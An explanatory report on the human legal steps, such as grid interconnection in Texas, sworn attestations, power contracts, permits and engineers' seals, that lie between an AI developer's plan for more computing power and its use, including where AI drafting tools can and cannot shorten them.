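# Permits, power contracts and legal signatories: the human steps in scaling AI development

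## What human steps lie between a plan for more computing power and its use

AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips in data centres, which use a lot of electricity. To use more chips, a developer needs a site, a grid connection, a power contract, permits, equipment and, where chips or computing services cross a border, sometimes an export licence. The developer has to get each of these from someone else, such as a landowner, a utility, a public official or a supplier. The law also reserves parts of the process for people and the companies they run, so an AI system may be able to write every document but have no legal authority to sign any of them.

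### Why developers need more computing power

Models trained with more computing power ("compute") have consistently turned out better. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Some of that growth needs no new buildings, because chips improve and developers train for longer. The rest comes from running more chips at once, which requires space and electricity.

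OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the only leading developer to have published the size of its computing fleet in units of electrical power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the fleet at about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A gigawatt would supply very roughly a million American homes. In 2025 about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training, and the other half to serving users. If the fleet tripled again in 2026, OpenAI alone would add 3.8 gigawatts that year. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy paper lobbying for quicker permits, forecast similarly steep growth for individual training runs, with a single run needing a 2-gigawatt data centre in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028.

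### The steps for a 1-gigawatt campus in Texas

The running example here is an invented campus in Texas that draws 1 gigawatt at full load. It closely resembles a real campus in Abilene, in the west of the state. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes a plan there for eight buildings with about 50,000 Nvidia processors in each. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment at Abilene drew 824 megawatts by late 2026. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 50 per cent, which puts the whole site at 1.0 to 1.2 gigawatts. The site costs about $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

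Crusoe builds the Abilene campus, Oracle owns the computing hardware, and OpenAI uses it. This arrangement is common, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. So a campus developer that trains no AI models handles most of the steps below, and the AI developer may sign only a contract to rent capacity.

The campus developer first buys, leases or takes an option on land. If the land is inside city limits, the developer may also need the council to change the zoning. *An unprecedented data center boom means new challenges for Texas* (Foxhall, Mahajan and Ford, 2026) describes an eight-hour meeting in San Marcos, south of Austin, where residents pressed the council to refuse such a change. The council voted the project down. Texas counties have little power over zoning, and about half of the 248 planned data centres that the reporters counted would be outside city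 limits.

The next step is interconnection, the process of studying, approving and building a connection to the grid. The developer deals with the local utility, which owns the wires, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid for most of the state, and the Public Utility Commission, which regulates both. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, a 2025 law, sets a threshold of 75 megawatts for a "large load", a customer big enough to need its own grid study. The example campus, at 1 gigawatt, is about 13 times that size. According to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*, before ERCOT studies a project, the developer must show that it controls the site, produce purchase orders or delivery schedules for specialised machinery, and post $50,000 per megawatt, which comes to $50 million for 1 gigawatt.

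A campus with a grid connection still has to buy electricity. In the competitive part of the Texas market, it buys from a retail electric provider, which may have the same parent company as the power stations. NRG (2025) described itself as such a parent in comments to the state commission. The campus developer can also build its own gas plant. At least three of the seven sites in OpenAI's Stargate programme, which includes Abilene, use on-site gas to avoid waiting for a grid connection. A site with no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's process, according to the American Public Power Association. Its main legal hurdle is the environmental permit, according to ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers.

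The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality issues permits for emissions from gas turbines and backup generators, while cities issue building permits. The state can act quickly. The Texas Tribune reports that a company applied on 23 December to install 519 megawatts of gas generators at a data centre near San Antonio and had its permit on 14 January.

Chips are the most important equipment, but developers also need turbines, transformers and switchgear, all from suppliers with other orders to fill. In 2025 Anthropic estimated the wait for some American-made grid components at around three years. Finally, an export licence matters only if chips or computing services go abroad, and the US Commerce Department decides whether to grant it. A Texas campus with American customers might never need one, but for a developer that wanted the same chips for a site in the Gulf, the licence might be the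 main cause of delay.

In practice, the order is looser. Anthropic's paper says that every approval except the grid connection must generally come before construction starts. At Abilene, however, different permits covered separate parts of the project. According to a timeline compiled by the data company Cleanview, Crusoe cleared land in June 2024 and finished the shell of the first building that December. It ordered its first ten gas turbines the same month, but didn't apply for the air permit for on-site generation until January 2025. The first 200 megawatts were running by September. When waits overlap like this, the total wait is shorter than their sum.

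### Who can act in law

Lawyers distinguish a natural person, a human being, from a legal person, which is anything that can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Humans are both. Companies such as Crusoe and Oracle are only legal persons, and they can act only through people. They do so under the law of agency, which allows one party (the agent) to act for another (the principal) and bind it. When a Crusoe vice-president with the right authority signs for ten turbines, Crusoe, not the vice-president, owes the money.

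A signature on a purchase order commits the company. On some official filings, the signature is also an attestation that the contents are true, and the person who signed, the signatory, can be penalized if they are false. Insuring an executive against prosecution is much harder than insuring a company against a bad contract.

The term "AI agent" is confusing here. Engineers use it for software that carries out tasks by itself, but American law does not currently treat an AI system as a natural or legal person, so it cannot be an agent in the legal sense. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, still expects such systems to use contracts and courts, as "consumers of law".

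### Five kinds of rule that favour humans

A project must pass many legal steps, which are acts or decisions that the law requires from a recognised person or body before work may continue. These steps exclude machines in different ways. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, sorts the rules that privilege humans into five kinds, and the Texas campus has an example of each.

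| Kind of rule | Rinehart's example | On the campus |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Architects, engineers and electricians need licences | A licensed engineer seals the structural drawings |
| Where humans must be involved | American freight trains need a crew of two | Two people bring in any transformer that travels by rail |
| Who decides | A doctor makes the final diagnosis, even if AI summarised the evidence | A city council votes on the zoning |
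| Who controls the machine | An airliner needs a pilot and copilot, however much the autopilot does | Certified operators staff ERCOT's control room, which can tell the campus to cut its grid use in an emergency |
| Who bears responsibility | Company officers certify regulatory filings | An officer vouches for what the campus developer has told the state |

Rinehart considers licensing the strongest form of exclusion, because a machine cannot qualify for a licence however good its work is. He cites a federal court in North Carolina that upheld the state's limits on drone operators, whose maps and models counted as unlicensed surveying. The operators were people, so the ruling decides nothing about AI, but it does show that accuracy is no defence for mapping a site without the required licence.

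Rules about who makes a decision let anyone or anything prepare the materials for it. Public Citizen, which campaigned against a very large campus near Amarillo, reports in *TCEQ Dismisses Community Concerns* that the state's environmental commissioners voted to refuse every request to challenge the project's three air permits. Software could have drafted the applications, the objections and the staff's analysis, but the commissioners would still have had to vote.

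The five kinds overlap. An engineer's seal, for example, both requires a licence and identifies who is responsible for the work. The kinds also matter at different times. Rules about who controls a machine apply mostly once the campus is running, so they add more to its payroll than to the wait before it opens. The list covers only law, but a custom, such as a turbine maker discussing a ten-figure order only with an executive it knows, may delay a project just as long.

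Rinehart counts seven states that passed laws in the past year to require human involvement in decisions on insurance coverage or reimbursement. He thinks political decisions about where humans must stay involved will determine how deeply AI changes the economy.

### What to ask of each step

For some steps between a plan for more computing power and its use, a statute names the person or office that must act. Others involve a human only because a form has a signature line or because everyone has always sent a person. An agency can redesign its form in a few weeks, but only a legislature can change a statute.

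The human steps also differ in how much judgement they require. ERCOT's entry check is close to a list of facts, such as whether the developer has the land and has posted the $50 million. The San Marcos vote was discretionary, so meeting a set of requirements could not guarantee approval. Better paperwork helps a great deal with a check like ERCOT's, but only somewhat with a discretionary vote.

If the campus developer breaks its power contract, the company is liable. An officer who knowingly certifies a false statement may be personally liable too, so officers will want to understand a document before signing it. That caution takes time, and encouraging it is much of the reason the law requires a named signatory.

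A slow step can still handle many cases at once, and a quick one may handle only a few. A council can settle a zoning case in one long evening, but it can't use that evening for other cases. ERCOT's new procedure is slow, but it takes more than 300 projects together in a first group, "Batch Zero". Utility Dive reported in June 2026 that ERCOT expected to publish the final transmission plan for the group in autumn 2027, and to open applications for the next one that summer. ERCOT needed to handle many projects at once because it had received 519 requests from large users in two years, against 24 in the year before, as Foxhall and her co-authors found in its records. BIC Magazine's *NRG's 1.2 GW Texas Generation Project Advances Through ERCOT Batch Zero Process* reports that one project close in size to the example, a 1.2-gigawatt plan by NRG, had a conditional place in the batch by September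 2026, with study and verification still to come.

Waiting times can also change suddenly for reasons unrelated to the project. In August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott halted approvals until state bodies had audited nearly 2,000 proposed data centres (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT paused its batch study the same day and later gave 10 December as its target for the audit reports. The environmental regulators had resumed reviewing permits by 18 November (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

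An AI could plausibly do all the work behind the signature on the turbine order. It could compare suppliers, negotiate delivery dates, fill in the contract and pass it to an officer to sign. That officer would then be a human proxy, a person who performs the legal step while an AI makes the underlying choice, and the human part of the job would last only as long as the officer spent reading. The human part of the zoning vote does not shrink in the same way. A council member may well ask an AI for advice, but the campus developer has no say in whether that happens or how the member uses the answer.

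## Getting a grid connection and a power contract

The campus developer first asks the local wires utility for 1,000 megawatts. The next steps are governed by Senate Bill 6, the 2025 law that set the 75-megawatt threshold, and by the rule that the state's Public Utility Commission wrote in project 58481 to carry it out. The commission published a draft of the rule in March 2026 and adopted a softer version on 18 September.

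### From the request to the first megawatt

The Texas Legislature told the commission to make large loads contribute to the utility's cost of connecting them. The law also set a minimum fee of $100,000 to start the first study, which checks whether the local wires and substations can carry the new demand. The draft rule would have increased that fee with the size of the project and added two other financial requirements. According to Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*, a 1-gigawatt customer would have had to provide $50 million in security, meaning cash or a guarantee that the utility can draw on if the customer fails to pay. It would also have paid a nonrefundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, or another $50 million.

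*Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that the commission backed off that second charge. Every large load now pays a flat $100,000 for the first study, according to *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (Novaknown, 2026), so the example campus pays the same as a site a thirteenth of its size. The change saves the developer $50 million, about 0.16 per cent of the site's construction cost.

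The final rule still requires security, but on easier terms. (The $50,000 per megawatt that Inside Climate News lists among ERCOT's entry conditions appears to be security, which a developer can get back.) Suppose the campus developer had posted $50 million, owed the utility $10 million and never drew the power. Under the draft, as summarised in Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, the utility would have taken its $10 million, refunded $8 million (a fifth of the rest) and put the other $32 million towards the grid investment that all its customers pay for. Under the final rule, the developer would get $40 million back. The utility also waits until a project is more than 24 months behind schedule, up from six in the draft, before it tells ERCOT that the capacity is going unused.

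These terms make it cheaper to hold a place in the queue, including for a project that nobody will build. ERCOT's queue stood at 474 gigawatts in August 2026, more than five times its grid's record demand. Software that can write a complete application in an hour makes speculative requests even easier to file. A flat $100,000 will not stop many of them, so the security and the sworn statements are the main filters.

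Governor Abbott's August audit added another step. ERCOT had already planned to check some of the proposals, and the order changed the timetable and added requirements (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). By September ERCOT was preparing to survey more than 400 data centres (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). Verification comes before the study, so a campus that filed its papers on time in July waited through the autumn, even after the state resumed reviewing environmental permits in November.

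Once the study is done, the developer signs an interconnection agreement with the utility. Under the draft rule, the developer had 30 days to sign and had to pay all the direct costs of the connection. The utility then builds or upgrades the lines and substations and energises the campus in phases, on a schedule the developer supplied at the start.

### Who has to swear, and to what

For the first batch of projects, ERCOT wrote two versions of a sworn form, with deadlines in July 2026. A customer fills in the version that fits its project's progress and returns it to the utility. Projects that have already committed substantial money use the more demanding version, which requires the land's deed, a purchase agreement or a lease that runs for at least five years after the campus reaches full load. Less advanced projects can use an option on the land instead.

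Both forms must be signed by a "representative, official, officer, or other authorized person with binding authority" over the company. The site engineer who knows the facts best may not qualify. The signatory swears to the contents before a notary, who must identify the signatory in person or, as Texas also allows, by video. The form refers to the signatory as "he or she". An AI system could fill in every other line, but it has no legally recognised authority over the company and cannot take an oath.

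ERCOT told the commission that it expected to accept a sworn attestation from an affiliate, a company under the same ownership. Arushi Sharma Frank, an energy consultant, noted in her newsletter that the commission approved the process with that clarification on the record. A developer that sets up a new company for each campus can therefore have the parent company's officers swear to the attestation.

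The forms specify no penalty for a false statement. Under Texas's general perjury law, lying under oath with intent to deceive is a crime if the law requires or authorises the oath, normally a misdemeanour with up to a year in jail. It is debatable whether ERCOT's planning guide counts as law for that purpose. The signatory swears only to the best of his or her "knowledge and belief", so an honest mistake is not perjury. For the company, losing its place in the queue is probably the bigger worry. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that Abbott warned in his order that projects could lose grid access if they failed to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effect on the community.

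Most of what the signatory swears to is a matter of record, and software could check it in minutes.

| Statement on the customer forms | What an AI could verify | What it commits the company to |
|---|---|---|
| The company controls enough land | The deed, lease or option, and the county's land records | Nothing new, since the land contract already binds it |
| It has ordered all equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive (demanding form only) | Purchase orders and suppliers' confirmations | Paying for the equipment, under the orders themselves |
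| It has given notice to proceed with building the connection (demanding form only) | The notice and its date | Paying for work that has now begun |
| It will use the power itself, or has a customer bound for at least five years from full load (demanding form only) | The contract's wording | Years of service to that customer at this site |
| It has no similar request elsewhere in Texas that would change this one | Other requests under the same or related names | Disclosing its alternatives |
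| Its demand will grow on a stated schedule | Whether the schedule matches earlier filings | Reporting any change |

The fifth row is the hardest for outsiders to check. A developer may file for three sites while intending to build only one, which makes sense for the developer but makes grid planning harder. ERCOT can see the three requests but not which site the developer prefers. If an AI system is choosing the sites, it may have better information about that preference than the officer does. The officer could then rely on the system's information and swear in good faith to something untrue.

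The demanding form also changes the order of the work, because the campus developer can sign it only after buying the equipment that takes longest to deliver and, if it is building for someone else, signing a contract with a tenant. At a site like Abilene, a turbine or transformer maker and the company renting the computing capacity must both sign before ERCOT has finished its study. Each of those contracts has its own signatory, so the sworn statement to ERCOT depends on several people having already signed.

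Utilities also have to make sworn statements about projects that were well advanced before the batch process began. On ERCOT's form, a utility officer states when the customer signed its study agreement and whether the two sides had a connection agreement by 15 December 2025. The officer also states whether a study completed by that date showed that the grid could serve the load reliably without major transmission work. That is an engineering conclusion, and the officer may well not be an engineer.

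### What software can do to the study

A grid study is mostly calculation. Engineers add the campus to a computer model of the network and work out how much power would flow down each line. They repeat this with each major line or power station out of service in turn, because the grid has to keep working if it loses any one of them. Where a line would overload, they add an upgrade to the model and run the calculations again. In further studies, they examine what happens in the first seconds after a fault.

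The results depend on who else is connecting. If the example campus and a neighbour both apply for a gigawatt from the same substation, the second applicant may need a new line that the first did not. If the first drops out, the second no longer needs the line and the utility has to redo its study. ERCOT called its old project-by-project method "lengthy and repetitive", Utility Dive reported, and Batch Zero avoids the repetition by studying the projects together. Demand under study had grown from just under 72 gigawatts to over 200 in 11 months of 2025, according to Henry in *Large Load Update*, and 80 of the projects were for more than a gigawatt each.

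Software has already greatly shortened this kind of work. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the Midwest, tested a program named SUGAR on a group of power stations that wanted to connect. SUGAR reproduced the first phase of MISO's study in about ten days, compared with nearly two years for the original, and its results were broadly similar. The Southwest Power Pool, on the Great Plains, is working with Hitachi and aims to cut its study times by 80 per cent. Both cases concern generators, but the calculations for a large load are much the same. SUGAR achieved its gain with conventional numerical software, without a language model. Newer AI systems could take on the work around the calculation, such as finding errors in a customer's data or drafting the report.

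The comparison with MISO slightly overstates the software's advantage, because some of a two-year study is spent waiting for customers to correct their data, or to decide whether to proceed once they have seen a cost estimate. Software can send queries immediately, but customers still need time to respond.

Even if the study were instant, someone at the utility would still have to accept the result, and the forms show that an officer may have to swear to it. Someone would also have to decide who pays. A dispute over "ride-through" shows how large the sums can be. When a fault makes the voltage dip, a data centre's protective equipment may switch the whole site to backup power, and the sudden loss of a gigawatt of demand can disrupt the grid more than the fault did. *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Texas commission approved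 rules requiring data centres to stay connected through such dips. An industry representative quoted in E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* put the cost to her members at between $500,000 and $1 million per megawatt.

At that rate the example campus would pay $500 million to $1 billion, or ten to twenty times the fee that the commission dropped in September. The estimate comes from an interested party, and a new campus can probably comply for less than an old one that has to replace equipment. Large users also argued that ERCOT has no authority over retail customers, and E&E News reported that they might sue. An AI could write both sides' briefs overnight, but a judge would still have to decide the case on the court's schedule.

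The physical work also takes time. An 18-month wait for equipment is ordinary, according to ERCOT's own form, and a new high-voltage line needs land, crews and planned outages on the lines it joins. If software cut the whole batch study to a few weeks, the campus would save only the time when the study alone was delaying it. That might be most of a year for a developer that has already ordered its transformers. If the developer is waiting for a new line, an earlier study helps mainly by letting the utility order the parts sooner.

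### The rest of the country

Texas can write its own rules because its main grid has few links with its neighbours. Elsewhere the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states, while the states regulate sales to final customers. On 18 June 2026, the day Texas approved Batch Zero, FERC concluded that most grid operators' rules for large loads were inadequate and ordered six operators to write new ones suited to their regions.

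Sharma Frank complained to Utility Dive that FERC had "punted the market design decision to dozens of individual utility operators". She also thought regional rules were unavoidable because the physics of each grid determines which solutions work there.

In October FERC rejected most of a plan from PJM, the grid operator for a region that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois. The operators filed their answers to the June orders on 16 November. According to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026), PJM proposed to study large loads and new power stations together in a single one-year review. The two are hard to separate because whether a line overloads depends on both where power enters the grid and where it leaves. An operator that studies loads and power stations in different queues has to guess at one while it calculates the other.

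Other operators focused on making costs more transparent, on flexible loads, whose owners agree to use less power when the grid is short, and on "bring your own capacity" rules, which require a data centre to arrange new generation to match its demand. FERC must approve all of these before they take effect.

PJM's year would be a little shorter than the wait in Texas, where customers filed their forms in July 2026 for a transmission plan that ERCOT then expected in autumn 2027. Both schedules have to leave time for customers to submit data, study the results, put up money and withdraw, so computing speed doesn't determine their length. Making the rules also takes time. The operators submitted their filings five months after FERC's orders, and utilities, states and data centre companies then comment before FERC's commissioners vote. Better drafting tools might shorten the time before filing,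 but they might also lead to many more comments for the commissioners' staff to read.

### What a large power contract contains

Customers state on ERCOT's forms whether they plan to get their electricity through a long-term purchase agreement, on-site generation or the open market. A Texas developer that buys from a retail provider needs a separate contract with the wires utility for delivery. In most other states, a single utility sells and delivers the electricity under a tariff, which is a published set of prices and conditions that the state regulator has approved.

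AEP Ohio, a wires utility in a state that also has retail competition, has one of the best-known tariffs for data centres. Ohio's regulator approved it in July 2025 for new sites above 25 megawatts. The customer pays for at least 85 per cent of the capacity it asked for, even if it uses less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including four for building up to full load. The customer must also show that it is financially sound and pay an exit fee if it cancels. If the example campus were in Ohio and never needed more than 500 megawatts, it would still pay for 850.

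The utility builds a substation and lines for one customer and recovers the cost over decades. If the customer leaves after three years, nobody else nearby can use a gigawatt, so households and small businesses pay the remaining cost. The tariff moves that risk to the customer, and it seems to have deterred less serious customers. After the new terms took effect, the data centre demand waiting to connect to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

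A company that sells the electricity itself faces a different risk. At full load all year, the campus would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At an illustrative price of $50 each, that costs $438 million a year, or $2.2 billion over five years. To offer a fixed price for that long, the seller has to buy much of the power in advance. If the market price then falls to $35 and the campus stops paying, the seller has to resell the power at a loss of $15 a megawatt-hour, or about $131 million a year. So it asks for collateral at the start, typically a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from a rich parent company, and often asks for more if the customer's credit rating falls.

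The seller therefore needs the signature of an officer who can bind a company with assets. An AI system could forecast the campus's demand, compare offers and negotiate the price, and might do all three better than the developer's staff, but it owns nothing that the seller could claim if the payments stopped. A human employee of the developer could not cover $131 million either. (The discussion of buying chips and equipment covers whether an AI's own agreement could bind a company.) A bank that issues the letter of credit will also want to examine the developer's accounts, which adds another firm and another set of signatories.

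Large contracts also specify when the supply can stop. Batch Zero has a route for customers who let ERCOT reduce their power when the local network is under strain. This may suit an AI developer, because a training run can save its progress and pause. Losing power for a few dozen hours a year does far less harm than waiting another year to connect. Serving users is harder to interrupt, though an operator with several sites can move some of the work elsewhere. Software is well suited to making the cuts because it can respond in seconds, but the company still makes the promise and will owe damages or lose its connection if the software fails.

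### Generating power on site

A campus that runs entirely on its own gas plant avoids ERCOT's study, the security and the sworn forms, although Utility Dive notes that it may still have to register with the state commission. It does not join the connection queue, so a pause in the queue like the one in August cannot delay it. But it still needs an air permit, and the August pause held up environmental permits too.

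A developer that leaves the queue to generate its own power from gas needs a gas supply contract, often a new pipeline, and turbines from makers with long order books. It also has to match supply to demand at every moment, which the grid would otherwise do. Twenty 50-megawatt turbines would only just supply the campus, so the developer has to buy several more in case one breaks down. When thousands of chips start or stop together, demand can also change faster than a turbine can respond, so the developer needs batteries to cover the difference. Many developers therefore use on-site gas to start running some of their chips early, and still apply for a grid connection.

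A data centre can also locate beside an existing power station. Texas reviews these arrangements closely because a plant that sells its output to a data centre next door may have less to send to everyone else. Under the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *16 TAC §25.205*, ERCOT has 120 days to study the arrangement, and the commission then has 60 days to decide. The deadlines total about six months, compared with more than a year in Batch Zero, but the commission can attach conditions to its approval. In July 2026 it approved an AI data centre next to a wind farm on the condition that the site cut its power use rapidly in a grid emergency (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). The order also limits the data centre's participation in demand response programmes, which pay customers for using less power.

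For the campus developer, on-site power replaces the oath to ERCOT with other human steps: a gas contract, a larger turbine order and an air permit. Most of the new counterparties are companies that want the sale, and a developer with enough money can get a supplier to sign within weeks, but it can't speed up ERCOT's schedule this way.

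## Getting construction and environmental permits

The campus developer also needs construction and environmental permits. Anthropic counted six main types of permit, covering land use and the environment at federal, state and local level. They apply separately to the data centre, its power plant and its transmission lines, but few projects need all six types for all three parts. The developer of a campus on private land, for example, may never deal with a federal agency.

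| Permission | When the Texas campus needs it | Who signs for the developer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning change | The site is inside city limits, on land zoned for something else | The landowner or a representative | The city council, by a vote after public hearings |
| Building permit | The site is inside city limits | The owner or contractor, with drawings sealed by licensed engineers and architects | The city's building official |
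| Air permit | The site has gas turbines or large backup generators | A company official, plus an engineer's seal if the project costs over $2 million | State environmental staff, or the three commissioners if someone contests it |
| Construction stormwater permit | The work disturbs one acre or more | A responsible corporate officer | State environmental staff |
| Permit to fill wetlands or streams | Federal law protects the water | The developer or its agent | The Army Corps of Engineers |
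| Federal environmental review | A federal agency provides land, money or a major permit | Nobody, because the review is the agency's own document | A senior official at the agency |

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. Anthropic's paper says these reviews can take years. It also describes state and local zoning as one of the most common reasons energy projects fail.

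### The officer who vouches for the application

The stormwater permit is a small part of a $32 billion project, but federal rules specify who must sign the application. The eCFR's *Signatories to permit applications and reports* (40 CFR 122.22) requires the signature of a "responsible corporate officer", meaning a president, secretary, treasurer or vice-president in charge of a principal business function, or someone else who makes decisions at that level. States that run the federal water permit programme themselves, as Texas does, must follow the same rules.

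The manager of a facility also qualifies if the company has given the manager authority to sign and to run the site, including a duty to recommend major investments. The manager must also be able to make sure that staff gather complete and accurate information. Once the permit is in force, the officer can authorise someone else in writing to sign the routine reports, either by name or by job title, such as plant superintendent.

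Each signatory certifies, under penalty of law, that he or she directed or supervised the preparation of the document under a system designed to ensure that "qualified personnel properly gather and evaluate the information submitted". The signatory also certifies that, after asking the people who manage that system or who gathered the information, he or she believes the information is true, accurate and complete. Signatories do not have to certify that they personally read or checked the figures.

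The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once required a vice-president or someone more senior to sign permit applications, under rules from May 1980. EPA (1982) quotes the certification then in force, in which signatories swore that they had "personally examined" the information and were familiar with it. Industry associations sued, and the agency settled in November 1981.

In the final rule (Federal Register, 1983), EPA reasoned that the top executives of large companies with sites all over the country could not reasonably know every application. It still wanted senior people to know about pollution control, and it worried that an environmental manager might lack the power to make the rest of the company produce good data, so it rejected a proposal to let any such manager sign. But it dropped the personal examination requirement. Signatories no longer had to supervise the preparers directly,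 and the preparers could be outside contractors. Nobody who commented on the proposal objected to the new certification.

The change from the 1980 wording makes it much easier to use AI drafting within the law. Under the old wording, an officer who signed a machine-written application without going through it would have sworn to something false. The officer now vouches for the process that produced the application. If a contractor can prepare the form, software can probably prepare most of it.

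The process still has people in it, however. The certification refers to qualified personnel, and to persons whom the officer has asked. If an AI system did all the work unsupervised, the officer would have nobody to ask. One environmental engineer who manages the software and can answer questions about it would probably be enough, although that reading is untested. (Officers who sign without asking anyone belong to the discussion of human proxies.)

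In a 1982 proposal about the owners of hazardous waste sites, EPA also explained why it wanted their signatures. A signed form gave the agency evidence that the owner knew about the waste, though the owner was legally bound "whether or not he signs".

### The engineer who vouches for the design

Engineers have less freedom to rely on other people's work. The structural and electrical drawings for a large data centre need the seal of a licensed professional engineer who was in "responsible charge" of the design. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, whose model law many states follow, defines this as direct control and personal supervision. Texas requires the engineer to personally make the engineering decisions, or to personally review and approve them before anyone acts on them. An engineer who seals a stranger's finished drawings after a quick look can lose their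 licence even if the drawings are correct.

The National Society of Professional Engineers applied the standard of responsible charge to AI in an ethics opinion, Case 24-02. In the hypothetical case, an engineer used AI to write a groundwater report and draft a set of plans. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the plans only a high-level review, and they had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local rules required. The society's ethics board found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge by sealing the plans without a proper review. It did not object to the drafting tool itself, and it saw no general duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it.

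The opinion is only advisory, since state boards decide who keeps a licence, but it follows the ordinary rule closely. An engineer may use an AI system much as they would use a junior colleague, and has to understand its work just as well.

A design can't be finished faster than the responsible engineer can review it. Suppose a team spends ten weeks drawing a building and the engineer spends two weeks reviewing it. Software that draws the building in an hour cuts the total from twelve weeks to about two. If the campus has eight buildings with the same design, the engineer can review the common parts once and then check what differs, such as the soil under each foundation. Hiring more engineers also helps, because they can divide responsibility for the structure, the cooling and the electrical system. An officer who certifies a process can cover many more applications in a week than an engineer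 who has to understand each design.

### Approvals with fixed criteria, and votes

A building official checks the drawings against the building code and has to issue the permit if they comply. Air permits work similarly, although the technical questions leave more room for argument. Texas also offers standard permits for some common equipment. The state sets the conditions for these in advance, and any plant that meets them qualifies.

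Regulators have to approve an air permit application that meets the standards even when residents object, Stribling reported in *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*. A public hearing on the permit is therefore not a vote on the project, though it can look like one. Hundreds of people came to a hearing in Southaven, Mississippi, in February 2026 to oppose a gas plant for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The state permit board approved the plant unanimously in March, although no resident spoke in its favour at the meeting, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.

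In a similar case in Memphis in December 2025, a county board voted 6–1 after a seven-hour meeting to reject an appeal against another xAI air permit, the Tri-State Defender reported. Texas's commissioners also rejected the challenges to the campus near Amarillo. Three cases are a small sample, but objectors have to show that an air permit breaks a rule, which is much harder than showing that the neighbours dislike it.

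Appeals still take time. The Memphis board decided about five months after the county issued the permit, and the Southaven board took eight. The delay matters less if the developer can build during the appeal.

A city council voting on zoning has much more freedom. It can refuse a project because of noise, water use or the view, and San Marcos refused one. Councils can also adopt a moratorium, a temporary ban on new approvals. St. Charles, Missouri, passed a one-year moratorium on data centres in August 2025, and other towns and counties have followed.

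Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American data centre projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Most of that value was in delayed projects, which may still go ahead, so the totals overstate what developers lost.

Opposition has grown since then. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that voters across the country "overwhelmingly rejected" data centre projects and initiatives on 3 November 2026. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, has more than 70 legal matters involving data centres (*The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*). Governor Abbott's halt in August was the widest of the year, and wider than any town could have imposed.

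A developer can use AI to prepare a better case to a council, or to find a site where fewer people will object. Choosing the site is probably more useful, because a campus outside city limits in Texas needs no zoning vote.

### AI on both sides of the desk

Developers and their consultants use language models to draft applications, and governments have begun to use AI to check them. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, California offered the city and county an AI program from Archistar that checks building plans against the building code. The governor's office predicted that it could cut a wait of weeks or months to hours or days.

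Honolulu's planning department said a bot that screens permit applications for completeness had cut the wait at that first stage from about six months to a few days. The applications then joined the queue for human examiners, who still needed months.

The US Department of Energy is funding PermitAI, a set of tools from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that search past environmental reviews, sort public comments and help staff with drafting. A full review can run to hundreds of pages, and much of the material on local wildlife or legal background repeats earlier reviews. In 2023, Congress set a two-year limit for the longest type of review, which faster drafting would help agencies meet.

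Some of the waiting is deliberate. Suppose a developer takes ten weeks to draft an application, the agency takes eight to assess it, and the public then has 30 days to comment, for a total of about 22 weeks. If AI cut the drafting and assessment times by 90 per cent, the total would fall to about six weeks. The comment period, which only a change in the law could shorten, would take up 70 per cent of that.

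The best-known AI errors are invented citations. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that a White House report on children's health cited at least seven studies that did not exist. By the end of that year, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed several hundred court cases involving AI-invented material. Environmental reviews also depend on citations, and opponents read the reviews closely for grounds to sue. A court that finds a serious flaw can send the review back to the agency, which could easily take more time than the AI saved. A simple program can check whether a cited study exists, but checking whether it supports the claim takes more work, and the official who approves the review is still responsible for getting that right.

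Objectors have the same tools. In Britain, a service called Objector helps homeowners to write objections to planning applications for £45. If a thousand residents each send a detailed legal argument, the agency has to deal with the substance of all of them. It can use AI to group the similar ones, but somebody with authority still has to approve the response. (Whether the law would let software make the decision itself comes up in the discussion of automated official decisions.)

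### The July 2025 executive order

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres. It covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, or whose backers have committed at least $500 million, so the example campus qualifies easily. Anthropic's paper, published the same month, took a similar approach. It proposed leasing federal land to avoid state and local zoning, and having agencies review the environmental effects of data centres as a group instead of starting again for each one.

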